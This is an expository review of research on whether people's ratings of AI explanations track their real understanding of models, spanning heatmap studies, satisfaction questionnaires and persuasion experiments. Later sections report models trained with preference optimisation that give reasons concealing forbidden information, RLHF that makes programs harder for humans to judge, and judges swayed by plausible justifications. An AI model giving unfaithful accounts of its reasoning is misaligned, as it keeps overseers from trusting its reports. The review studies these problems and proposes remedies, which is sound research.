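Confidence is more informative about individual answers. In the 2023 study, people who saw photographs as references were right more often when they were more confident, and this held for almost all the models. With synthetic references, it held for two models at most. Colin and colleagues report correlations of 0.34 between confidence and description match and 0.30 between confidence and agreement, apparently across individual features rather than models. These correlations are weak, but they suggest that people have some sense of which features they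 understand.

Participants in the older test were also better able to learn to judge their own understanding, because they found out after every question whether they had been right. People who write descriptions get no such immediate check, so someone who looks at nine photographs of dogs and writes "dogs" has no way to discover that the feature responds to collars.

Self-reports can also understate understanding. Before the main test, Borowski and colleagues asked participants how intuitive they found the synthetic images for three units, on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers had chosen units that looked easy to interpret, but the ratings varied widely and averaged near the middle of the scale. The same participants then scored 82% with synthetic images in the main test. Some may have used the images successfully without being able to say what they showed, although ruling out wrong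 answers probably helped too.

People can name a feature correctly and still predict its activations poorly. Chiaburu and colleagues asked 16 people to describe two features and then predict how strongly each would fire in different parts of new images. The study scored these predictions against the features' actual activations, so it needed neither heatmaps nor an embedding model. Most participants recognised that one feature was related to branches and the other to water. Yet their predictions correlated with the true activations at only 0.51 and 0.63 on average, while a language model that read captions of the images reached 0.66 and 0.88. In six of the twenty test images, the feature did not fire. Seven participants recognised all or nearly all of these, and they had written more detailed descriptions than the others. A correct label like "water" can be too vague for people to predict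 when the feature will not fire.

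## Ratings compared with the ability to predict the model

People in the vision studies judged single features, and they were most confident about the model whose features they located worst. When an explanation concerns a model's output instead, researchers can ask the same people to rate the explanation and to predict what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020) ran an early comparison of this kind in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, tested some of them twice, and collected 2,166 predictions across 39 tests.

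One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The five kinds of explanation were LIME; Anchor, which gives a rule under which the output is very likely to stay the same; the most similar prototype; a series of small edits that reverses the output; and a combination of these four.

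In the forward simulation test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. The model was right on only half the new inputs, so knowing the correct answers did not help. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and its output and predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

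The students also answered the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a scale from 1 to 7. The table compares their average ratings with how many percentage points their accuracy changed once they had explanations.

| Explanation | Film reviews: rating | Film reviews: change | Census: rating | Census: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
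| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Edits to the opposite output | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| Combination | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |

On the census data, LIME had both the highest rating and the largest gain, which was the only statistically significant one in the table. The combination had the second-highest rating on both datasets but made almost no difference on the census data. Most of the changes have a margin of error of 9 or 10 points, so the table cannot show whether higher-rated explanations are more useful.

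Hase and Bansal therefore looked at individual answers in the counterfactual test. If ratings are informative, students should predict better after explanations they rate highly. The estimated effect of a rating of 5 instead of 4 was between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for census data. They found no evidence that ratings predicted accuracy, but say they have not ruled out an association. That caution is warranted, because an effect of 5 points per step would add up to about 30 points between ratings of 1 and 7.

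### Preferences and decisions

Most people use a model to make good decisions, not to predict what the model will do. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two tasks, using the question of whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate of food. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and explained its answers with either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

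In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 65 people saw the AI's answer with an explanation and then gave their own answer.

| | Predicting the AI | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the photographs | 62% | 37% |
| Preferred the ingredient list | 38% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right: photographs / list | – | 78% / 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong: photographs / list | – | 63% / 48% |

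People who made the decision preferred the ingredient list to the photographs, although it made them more likely to accept a wrong answer. Their overall accuracy was about the same with both explanations, because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been less reliable, they would probably have been clearly more accurate with the photographs.

People who predicted the AI's answer had the opposite preference, though their accuracy was 64% with either explanation. Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to effort, since people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer but can skim it and accept the answer when making a decision. When 11 more people made the decisions while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention, eight preferred the photographs. A preference from a prediction task may therefore not hold in everyday use.

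Even an explanation with no content can affect people's behaviour. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People alone were right 51.1% of the time, close to chance, while the classifier was right 87% of the time. Lai and Tan measured trust as the share of the classifier's predictions that people followed, not as a rating. Showing a heatmap of random words alongside the prediction significantly increased trust, to 73.4%. A real heatmap increased it further, to 78.7%, so the content also mattered.

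Following the classifier more often was sensible in this case. Accuracy was 61.9% when people saw only the prediction and 72.5% when they also saw the real heatmap. But the random heatmap would presumably have affected trust in much the same way if the classifier had been bad.

The exit survey asked whether the hints had influenced people's decisions. Those who said yes were more accurate in five of the eight conditions with hints, significantly in three, including the one with the random heatmap. That condition also showed the classifier's prediction, and people who followed it more often would usually do better. So people's reports about the hints can correlate with their performance even when the explanation is worthless.

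Experts may also trust a system more when it comes with explanations. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts who marked brief arousals in sleep recordings gave a mean trust rating of 8.8 to an AI with explanations and 7.3 to one without. They gave their own manual scoring 8.4. The researchers see this as a strong sign of misplaced trust, but trusting a system more than oneself is a mistake only if the system is less accurate.

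People may also misjudge how well explanations help them make everyday choices. Zhong and Negre (2024), in *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems*, tested six ways to explain a film recommendation. People thought that "This movie is similar to movies you watched before" best helped them decide quickly and well. Yet they took 6.0 seconds to rate a film after reading it, compared with 4.8 seconds when they saw the film's average rating. It was also one of the worse explanations for helping people estimate how much they would like the film once they knew more about it, but those differences were not significant.

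### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Many researchers use a standard questionnaire instead of writing their own questions. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues developed one such questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They defined satisfaction as "the degree to which users feel that they understand" the system, so someone who wrongly feels that they understand still counts as satisfied.

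*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reproduces a version with eight statements, which people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The first is that the rater understands how the model works. The others are that the explanations are satisfying, sufficiently detailed, complete and useful for the rater's goals, and that they show how to use the model, show how accurate it is, and let the rater judge when to trust it.

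Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of researchers in explainable AI which draft statements were essential, and dropped one that many found confusing. They also computed Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer the different items. For k items with an average correlation of r, its standardised form is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

They report a high alpha of 0.86, which shows that the items measure something in common, but not what that is. To check whether the scale separates good explanations from bad, they had eight volunteers rate explanations of familiar technology such as cruise control. The good explanations scored higher, though the difference was only marginally significant. The bad ones were sparse, with irrelevant details and some errors, so we can learn little from the test about how people would rate a polished but false explanation.

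### Varying how correct an explanation is

To find out how ratings respond to false explanations, researchers need to know how false each one is. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore invented both the data and the model. They generated curves of 200 points that rose and fell at random, then added a peak or a valley 30 points long at a random place. The simulated AI assigned curves with an added peak to class A and curves with an added valley to class B. Because the random part of the curve had similar peaks and valleys, people needed a heatmap to see which one determined the class.

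A fully correct heatmap covered the added peak or valley. For the other versions, the researchers moved the highlighted area sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the peak or valley. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. They never showed whether the feature was a peak or a valley, so participants also had to look at the curve.

Each of 200 people saw heatmaps of only one correctness level. They predicted the AI's output in 20 training trials, with the right answer shown after each, and then 20 test trials without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. After the trials, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

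| Correctness of the heatmaps | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | .237 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | .179 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | .544 | .131 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | .525 | .125 | 2 of 48 |

The researchers ran two tests on each planned comparison. The first checked whether accuracy was significantly lower with the less correct heatmaps. A non-significant result could mean either that there was no drop or that there were too few participants to detect one, so the second test checked whether they could rule out a drop of 0.10 or more, equivalent to two extra mistakes in 20 trials.

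| Comparison | Drop in accuracy (95% interval) | Significant drop? | Drop of 0.10 ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | .066 (−.017 to .148) | No (p = .059) | No (p = .206) |
| 100% to 70% | .146 (.070 to .222) | Yes | No |
| 100% to 55% | .165 (.090 to .240) | Yes | No |
| 85% to 70% | .081 (.019 to .142) | Yes (p = .006) | No |
| 70% to 55% | .019 (−.032 to .070) | No | Yes (p = .001) |

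The comparison of 100% with 85% is inconclusive because it failed both tests. The estimated drop of 0.066 has a standard error of about 0.042, so it is 1.6 standard errors from zero and 0.8 from 0.10, and each test required about 1.7. The data are therefore consistent with no loss, but also with almost three extra mistakes in 20 trials. The standard error was large partly because accuracy varied widely among people with fully correct heatmaps, from very high to no better than guessing.

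Baer and colleagues suggest that below some threshold between 100% and 70%, further errors make no difference. But participants' accuracy at 70% was already so close to guessing that it could hardly have fallen by another 0.10. It is also unclear how the misplaced heatmaps lowered accuracy. Participants trained with heatmaps of the same quality as those in the test, so the errors may have kept them from discovering the rule, from applying it, or both.

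### How the ratings changed

After the test, participants rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works. Agreement was 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%, although accuracy in both groups was close to guessing. Between 100% and 70% correctness, agreement fell by only about a third, while the margin over guessing shrank by more than three quarters, from 0.19 to 0.04.

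Averaged over the four groups, the five ratings correlated with each other at 0.65 to 0.83 but with accuracy at no more than 0.24. The formula above gives an alpha of at least 0.90 for five items with correlations of at least 0.65. A questionnaire can therefore easily pass the usual check for consistency even when its ratings are only weakly related to how well people can predict the model.

Among people shown fully correct heatmaps, however, ratings correlated with accuracy in predicting the model at 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, the correlations were mostly near zero. If this result holds up, earlier studies may have failed to find a link because of the explanations they used. People may have some sense of whether they understand an accurate explanation, but not notice when an inaccurate one has misled them. Ratings would then be a poor way to find out whether an explanation is accurate,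 because researchers would need to know that before relying on the ratings.

Baer and colleagues treat the exception as exploratory. Their planned tests concerned accuracy, not ratings, and the groups were small. With 51 people, a correlation of 0.28 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.52, which overlaps heavily with the interval for a correlation of zero. They also split the group with fully correct heatmaps into the 23 people who got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right and the 28 who did not. The correlations were 0.21 to 0.33 among the 23 and −0.15 to 0.10 among the 28, but these estimates are even less precise.

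At the two lowest correctness levels, people's accuracy also varied little more than it would by chance. If everyone had guessed on 20 trials, the standard deviation of their accuracy would have been √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.11, close to the 0.13 the researchers observed. Most of the differences between people were therefore luck, which no rating could predict. This does not explain the result at 85%, where accuracy varied more but most of the correlations were still near zero.

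### When ratings and performance agree

Ratings tracked performance in some ways in two 2025 studies. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, taught 189 people to choose the best age to start claiming US Social Security payments. Everyone saw the best answer after each of ten practice problems. One group saw nothing else, another also saw an explanation that added no new information, and a third also saw a useful explanation. In a test without explanations, the third group made significantly smaller errors than the second, but the two groups rated their explanations as equally satisfying.

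However, individuals who gave higher ratings tended to make smaller errors. Two of the three ratings correlated with error at −0.39 and −0.32, about as strongly as Baer and colleagues found with fully correct heatmaps. Satisfaction with the AI agent itself did not correlate significantly with error.

These findings are compatible, because a rating can reflect how well someone did without reflecting how much the explanation helped. Shymanski and colleagues showed participants their error and bonus payment after every answer in the test, and collected the ratings at the end. People who knew they had done well may have viewed the whole experience more favourably. The participants with the heatmaps got no feedback during their test, so they had less evidence of how well they had done.

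In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025) found agreement between groups. They showed 271 people how a system recommends a restaurant to five friends based on each friend's ratings. The system used one of three rules: choose the restaurant with the highest total rating, the one whose lowest rating is highest, or the one with the most ratings above 3. Participants saw no explanation, a sentence, or a sentence with a chart. They then answered six questions in which they predicted a recommendation, changed one or spotted a wrong one. They also rated how well they understood the system.

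The explanations had no significant effect on test scores or on people's ratings of their own understanding, but the choice of rule affected both. People scored lower on the rule that counted ratings above 3 than on the rule about the lowest rating, and felt they understood it less well than the rule about totals. Test scores and self-ratings therefore each support the same two broad conclusions, that the explanations did not help and that the counting rule was the hardest to understand.

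Waterschoot and colleagues also asked for the ratings twice, before and after the six questions. People rated their understanding lower the second time, and the analysis used these later ratings. Trying to use what they had learned apparently showed some people that they understood less than they thought, which is a good reason to collect ratings after a test instead of before it.

Ratings and accuracy also agreed in the food experiment. People who saw the AI's answers with explanations made the right decision 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only the answers. They also gave higher ratings for helpfulness (3.78 compared with 3.26 out of 5), trust and understanding. People were therefore right to rate having an explanation above having none, although they preferred the explanation that was worse at revealing errors. The evidence for the gain in accuracy is weaker than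 its p-value of .02 suggests, because the analysis apparently treated about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent.

### Predicting the model without knowing its rule

Low correlations with prediction accuracy count against ratings only if prediction is a good measure of understanding. Among the people with fully correct heatmaps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right. Only about one person in 170 would do so by guessing, so nearly all of them must have learned something. Yet only 12 could name the rule, while nine described a different pattern and two reported none.

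Some participants may have recognised the right shapes without being able to put the rule into words. Others may have learned to use the heatmap without forming a correct idea of the AI. Conversely, at 85% correctness, 17 people named the rule but only eight of them got at least 16 trials right, perhaps because a misplaced heatmap makes even a known rule hard to apply. The descriptions are also an imperfect measure, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as a correct answer.

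A prediction test can also miss knowledge that people can use. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, returned to the genuine and fake hotel reviews. Participants guessed the classifier's output for a review, then tried to change that output by editing the review without changing the opinion it expressed. They saw explanations during training rounds but not test rounds. The table gives the results for a classifier based on BERT, with about 25 people in each group.

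| Explanation during training | Outputs guessed correctly | Outputs changed by editing (test rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients (a gradient-based attribution) | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a linear surrogate | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| The same weights and a list of the 40 strongest words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses, but people who had seen the word list changed the classifier's output more than twice as often as people without explanations. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations between words and outputs without knowing how all the words in a review combine. Someone who knows that certain words push the classifier towards "genuine" can add them to a review, but may still be unable to predict the output for a review that contains words of both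 kinds.

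## Written explanations and training for approval

The explanations in these prediction tests were mostly heatmaps, rules, examples and lists of words. A language model can also explain its output in sentences, either by writing out its reasoning before it answers (a *chain of thought*) or by justifying the answer afterwards. Sentences are harder to check than heatmaps. For example, a model might label the review "The plot was terrible." as negative only because of the full stop, but write that the reviewer condemns the plot, which is true and sounds like a good reason.

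Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without information about how it reached that answer. It can therefore write a reason for almost any answer. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested what readers learn from such reasons. In one example, GPT-4 explained that it would be hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it isn't.

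On yes-or-no questions, about 80% of people's inferences from an explanation matched the model's answers to related questions. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, only 38% matched. People also rated how factually correct and coherent the explanations were. Among explanations of the same question, these ratings correlated at only 0.01 to 0.02 with the share of correct inferences, while different raters' scores correlated with each other at almost 0.4. Disagreement between raters therefore can't fully explain the near-zero correlation, but each explanation had relatively few follow-up questions, which also pushes correlations towards zero.

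Written explanations can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that language models predicted another model's behaviour 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurately when they could read its explanations. But the explanations that readers approve of may not be the informative ones.

### Rating explanations of hate speech labels

Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland, asked people to rate faithfulness directly. Eight participants saw 100 hate speech classifications in four conditions:

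- the label from a BERT classifier, with no explanation
- an explanation written by a GPT model on its own
- a GPT explanation written with BERT's label as input
- a GPT explanation that also drew on scores from SHAP, a feature attribution method

Raters scored plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness from 1 to 5, giving 9,600 ratings in total. The correlations between rated faithfulness and the study's measure of true faithfulness were all below 0.03. Adding SHAP scores raised rated faithfulness by about 0.17 points but did not help people recognise faithful explanations.

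However, the measure of true faithfulness came from human highlights in the HateXplain dataset. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, the dataset's annotators marked text that could justify their own decisions. Like other human highlights, these marks therefore contain no information about the classifier. The result shows that participants' ratings did not follow other people's highlights, but it does not show whether participants could have detected a mismatch with the classifier.

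In another result, which doesn't depend on the highlights, participants' trust was 96% to 98% as high when the classification was wrong as when it was right. Eight people are too few to establish how common this is, but the result suggests that these participants weren't using the explanations to catch errors.

### Arguments for and against the same answer

A persuasive text can also change what people think of the answer. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 common-sense questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge. They had GPT-4o argue for and against the correct answer and one wrong answer to each question. People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The study collected 3,000 new human ratings, five for each answer in each condition with arguments.

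| Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, correct | 4.10 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General, correct | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

People rated correct answers to social questions 1.76 points above wrong ones when they saw no arguments. The gap shrank to 1.03 points when each answer came with an argument in its favour. For general knowledge questions, it shrank from 1.94 to 1.05 points.

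Part of this is because supporting arguments lowered the ratings of correct answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, which may also matter. Comparing arguments for an answer with arguments against it avoids that problem, and the same answer still scored 0.6 to 1.1 points higher with an argument in its favour than with one against it.

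The researchers repeated the experiment with 17 language models, which gave 13,600 ratings. An argument for a wrong answer raised the models' ratings by 0.8 to 1.0 points on average, about twice as much as it raised people's ratings. GPT-4o might have had an advantage with other OpenAI models, but ratings from other developers' models rose almost as much.

### How preference optimisation works

If people and models reward convincing text, training on their judgements may produce more of it. Developers commonly train chatbots in this way, by a procedure called preference optimisation. One version works as follows:

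1. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. A reward model learns to predict their choices, as R3's did for heatmaps.
3. The language model writes several responses to each new prompt, and the reward model scores them.
4. Training makes the language model more likely to write the response with the highest score and less likely to write the one with the lowest.

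For the last step, direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))])

A is the response with the highest score and B the one with the lowest. p is a response's probability under the model in training, and p₀ is its probability before training. σ is the logistic function, and β limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the loss falls to 0.63.

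The formula uses only the text of the responses. If A contains a false account of how the model got its answer, training makes that account more likely along with the rest of the response. Training can also make the answers themselves harder to judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that human evaluators' error rate in judging a model's programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

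### Training on reasons that hide a forbidden source

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested how preference optimisation affects a model's stated reasons. They used prompts that contain useful information and an instruction not to use it.

In their Math Book setting, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, answers multiple-choice algebra problems. Each prompt includes a "math book" that contains the solution to that problem, and an instruction not to use the solutions. In their BiasQA setting, the model chooses a male or female pronoun for a person whose profession appears in the sentence, and the prompt includes an instruction not to rely on stereotypes.

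The researchers tested whether the model used the forbidden information by replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". Before any training, Llama solved 74.8% of the algebra problems with the solution present and 56.7% without it. It mentioned using the solutions in only 1.6% of its responses.

The reward models gave the model no reason to mention the forbidden solutions. Among correct responses to the Math Book prompts, one of the reward models gave lower scores to those that acknowledged using the solutions than to those that did not. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses, without any training, raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while acknowledgements fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The solutions do not account for all of the rise in accuracy, because the same selection raised accuracy without them from 56.4% to 78.6%.

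Ferreira and colleagues then trained Llama with DPO, using two reward models of different sizes (8 and 27 billion parameters). They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct (or stereotypical) answer only when the forbidden information was present, and the explanation didn't mention that information. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations for the model's most likely response and for the majority among 16 sampled responses.

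| Training | Math Book, single | Math Book, majority | BiasQA, single | BiasQA, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| 8B reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| 8B reward model with causal evidence | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| 27B reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| 27B reward model with causal evidence | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

Training with the 27B reward model made unfaithful explanations more common in every column, most of all on BiasQA. Training with the 8B reward model made them more common on Math Book but not on BiasQA. Preference optimisation therefore doesn't always make explanations less faithful, and the effect depends on what the reward model scores highly.

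The rows with causal evidence show the proposed remedy. For each response, the researchers also ran Llama on the prompt without the forbidden information. If the correct or stereotypical answer disappeared, they added a sentence such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK" to the response before scoring it. The reward model could then penalise a violation that the response had concealed.

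This helped a great deal on BiasQA, where unfaithful explanations became rarer than before training. On Math Book the improvement was small, and the figures in the majority column stayed above the untrained model's 27.2%. A simpler version, which added the sentence whenever the answer changed, made results on Math Book slightly worse with the 27B reward model. In a separate check, adding the sentence to every response did little, so the benefit came from the evidence and not just the wording.

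The researchers added the sentence whether or not Llama had already acknowledged using the information. Acknowledging this therefore earned no extra reward, and the method mainly discourages using the information, which may be why acknowledgements remained rare on Math Book. On BiasQA, for single responses with the 27B reward model, the evidence lowered the share of stereotypical answers from 65.9% to 62.4% and raised the share of responses that acknowledged a stereotype from 25.8% to 29.5%. The BiasQA figures are less certain because the language model that checked for acknowledgements agreed with the researchers' labels 79% of the time, compared with 95% on Math Book.

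The remedy also requires knowing in advance which information to remove. And a language model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs, so some changes in the answer will be due to chance. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise this problem for faithfulness tests of language models in general.

### Judges that are models

A developer might have models judge the responses to try to avoid human weaknesses. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can read both images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was right. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones, and the researchers varied only the explanation accompanying each answer.

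| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Plain justifications misled the judges as much as arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques. The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, so Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its general readiness to accept. If W is the share of wrong answers rejected, C is the share of correct answers rejected, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, then

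discriminability = z(W) − z(C)

criterion = ½ × [z(W) + z(C)]

A lower criterion means that the judge accepts more readily. The averages in the table give a discriminability of 0.54 and a criterion of −0.46 without explanations, and a discriminability of 0.61 and a criterion of −0.84 with plain justifications. When the researchers calculated both measures for each judge separately, they also found a significant shift towards acceptance and no clear change in discriminability.

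Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points despite this shift, because accepting more of the correct answers largely offset accepting more of the wrong ones. The harm is greater when judges evaluate a weak model. If only 30% of a model's answers are right, judges with the average rates in the table would accept 63% of all its answers without explanations and 75% with plain justifications.

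The judges responded to the content of the explanations. Explanations taken from other questions made all 14 judges more likely to reject answers, and empty text that only resembled an explanation had a slight effect in the same direction. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw plausible explanations. On a separate set of easy questions, which the judges could answer correctly themselves 93% of the time, persuasive arguments still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to decide conservatively helped on average, but the effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for one model to a loss of 1 point for another.

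### Rewarding explanations that predict the model

Another option is to reward explanations for correctly predicting the model's behaviour, whether or not people find them convincing. Chen and colleagues suggested this in 2023. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained a model to write reasoning that lets a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed prompt. They added a cue to many of the prompts, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and removed it from the changed versions.

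When the original reasoning failed the test, the model rewrote it to state the cue's influence, and training favoured the rewritten version. On one dataset of sentence pairs, the second model detected a cue's influence in 87% of cases, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The trained model may follow the professor as often as before, but this reward, unlike the reward models in the Math Book experiment, doesn't penalise it for acknowledging that it does.

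The gains were much smaller for other kinds of change. On varied questions written by a language model, prediction improved by about 2 percentage points at best, and in some datasets it improved only because the model's answers had become more consistent. Training also helped little with cues that count against an answer. A model can evidently learn to report one kind of influence without learning to report others.

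He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, apply the idea to reward models, which normally output a score and no reason. Their explainer is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses, knows which one the reward model scored higher, and describes behaviours that may account for the difference, such as breaking a solution into ordered steps. Each description then faces two tests:

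- Another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, and the score should rise.
- It removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring response, and the score should fall.

The rewrites are meant to change nothing else. Descriptions that pass both tests become the preferred examples for DPO, and an equal number that fail at least one test become the rejected examples. This is the same training procedure that made Llama's explanations less faithful, but here the preferences come from experiments on the reward model being explained.

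The table shows results on new response pairs for an explainer based on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, before and after DPO. The last column is the share of pairs where the description correctly predicted which response the reward model preferred.

| Reward model explained | Passed both tests, GPT-4o | Passed both tests, explainer | Preference predicted, explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 35.6% | 32.3% → 48.4% | 73.6% → 91.6% |
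| Skywork | 35.0% | 27.1% → 41.4% | 60.8% → 86.2% |
| RM-Mistral | 38.1% | 38.0% → 42.9% | 78.5% → 86.8% |

The tests on rewritten responses are stronger evidence than predicting the original preference, which is easier because the explainer already knew which response had won and could describe its most obvious qualities. After training, more than half the descriptions still failed at least one of the two tests. A pass can also be misleading if the rewrite changed something else, such as making a response longer as well as more formal.

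Some of the behaviours that He and colleagues found, including padding, more polished language and repeating the user's details, are poor reasons to prefer a response. Exposing them makes it possible to repair the model, as with the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting". The researchers added these behaviours to the worse response in pairs that people had already judged, then retrained the reward models to keep preferring the better one. On a benchmark of responses designed to exploit reward models, RM-Mistral's score rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. Skywork's score rose from 76.9% to 78.0% with the targeted data and to 77.6% with the ordinary data.

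## Arguments over human approval as the criterion

He and colleagues trained their explainer without asking anyone whether its descriptions were convincing. If this method works, it is not obvious why human approval, meaning a favourable rating or choice, should be the standard. The case for it has three premises: an explanation is for someone, it succeeds if that person understands, and people can report whether they understand. If all three are true, asking people is the right test, and any measure computed without asking them is only a substitute.

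### An explanation is for someone

De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009), in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, point out that we can say a theory explains a phenomenon without mentioning anybody, but understanding requires someone who understands. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about how much this matters. Carl Hempel held that a good explanation is a valid argument deriving an event from general laws, and he left the feeling of understanding to psychologists. Peter Achinstein saw explaining as an act meant to make something understandable, so its quality depends on the audience.

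Hempel's view suits the laws of physics better than it suits heatmaps, which researchers make for people to look at. The first premise is therefore easy to accept here. The second is ambiguous about what the person has to understand. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan, and the explanation given is that the applicant has a high income. A loan officer who reads this will understand why a bank might lend to this person, but will understand the model only if it actually used income.

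Michael Scriven, an early critic of Hempel, argued that an explanation must make something clear that was not clear before. But he also insisted that understanding can be tested objectively, and that examinations do this. Someone who agrees with Scriven can accept the first two premises and still see no reason to ask people for their opinion of an explanation.

### Can people tell whether they understand?

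The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil tested something close to the third premise with everyday objects such as zips and can openers. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes it, the experiment went as follows:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work.
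4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) reports that participants' ratings of their initial understanding dropped strongly each time they re-rated it. Many were shocked by their own ignorance. People overrated themselves much less on facts such as national capitals, on film plots, and on procedures such as cooking pasta. This overconfidence, known as the illusion of explanatory depth, mainly concerns how things work, which is also what explanations of AI models are supposed to convey.

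The experiment compares one self-rating with another, so it doesn't measure exactly how much people understood. Still, it is hard to see why they would lower their ratings after trying to explain a zip if the first ratings had been right. One cause Keil suggests is that we may mistake what we can read off an object in front of us for something we know. This applies directly to people who rate heatmaps, since they usually have the heatmap in front of them.

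Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues more broadly that the feeling of having understood comes partly from two biases, overconfidence and hindsight. In one study he cites, people who gave odds of 100 to 1 that they were right were right only 73% of the time. In another, people estimated the chances of various outcomes of Nixon's 1972 trip to China and the Soviet Union. When they were asked three to six months after the trip what they had predicted, 84% showed hindsight bias, typically remembering their estimates as more accurate than they had been.

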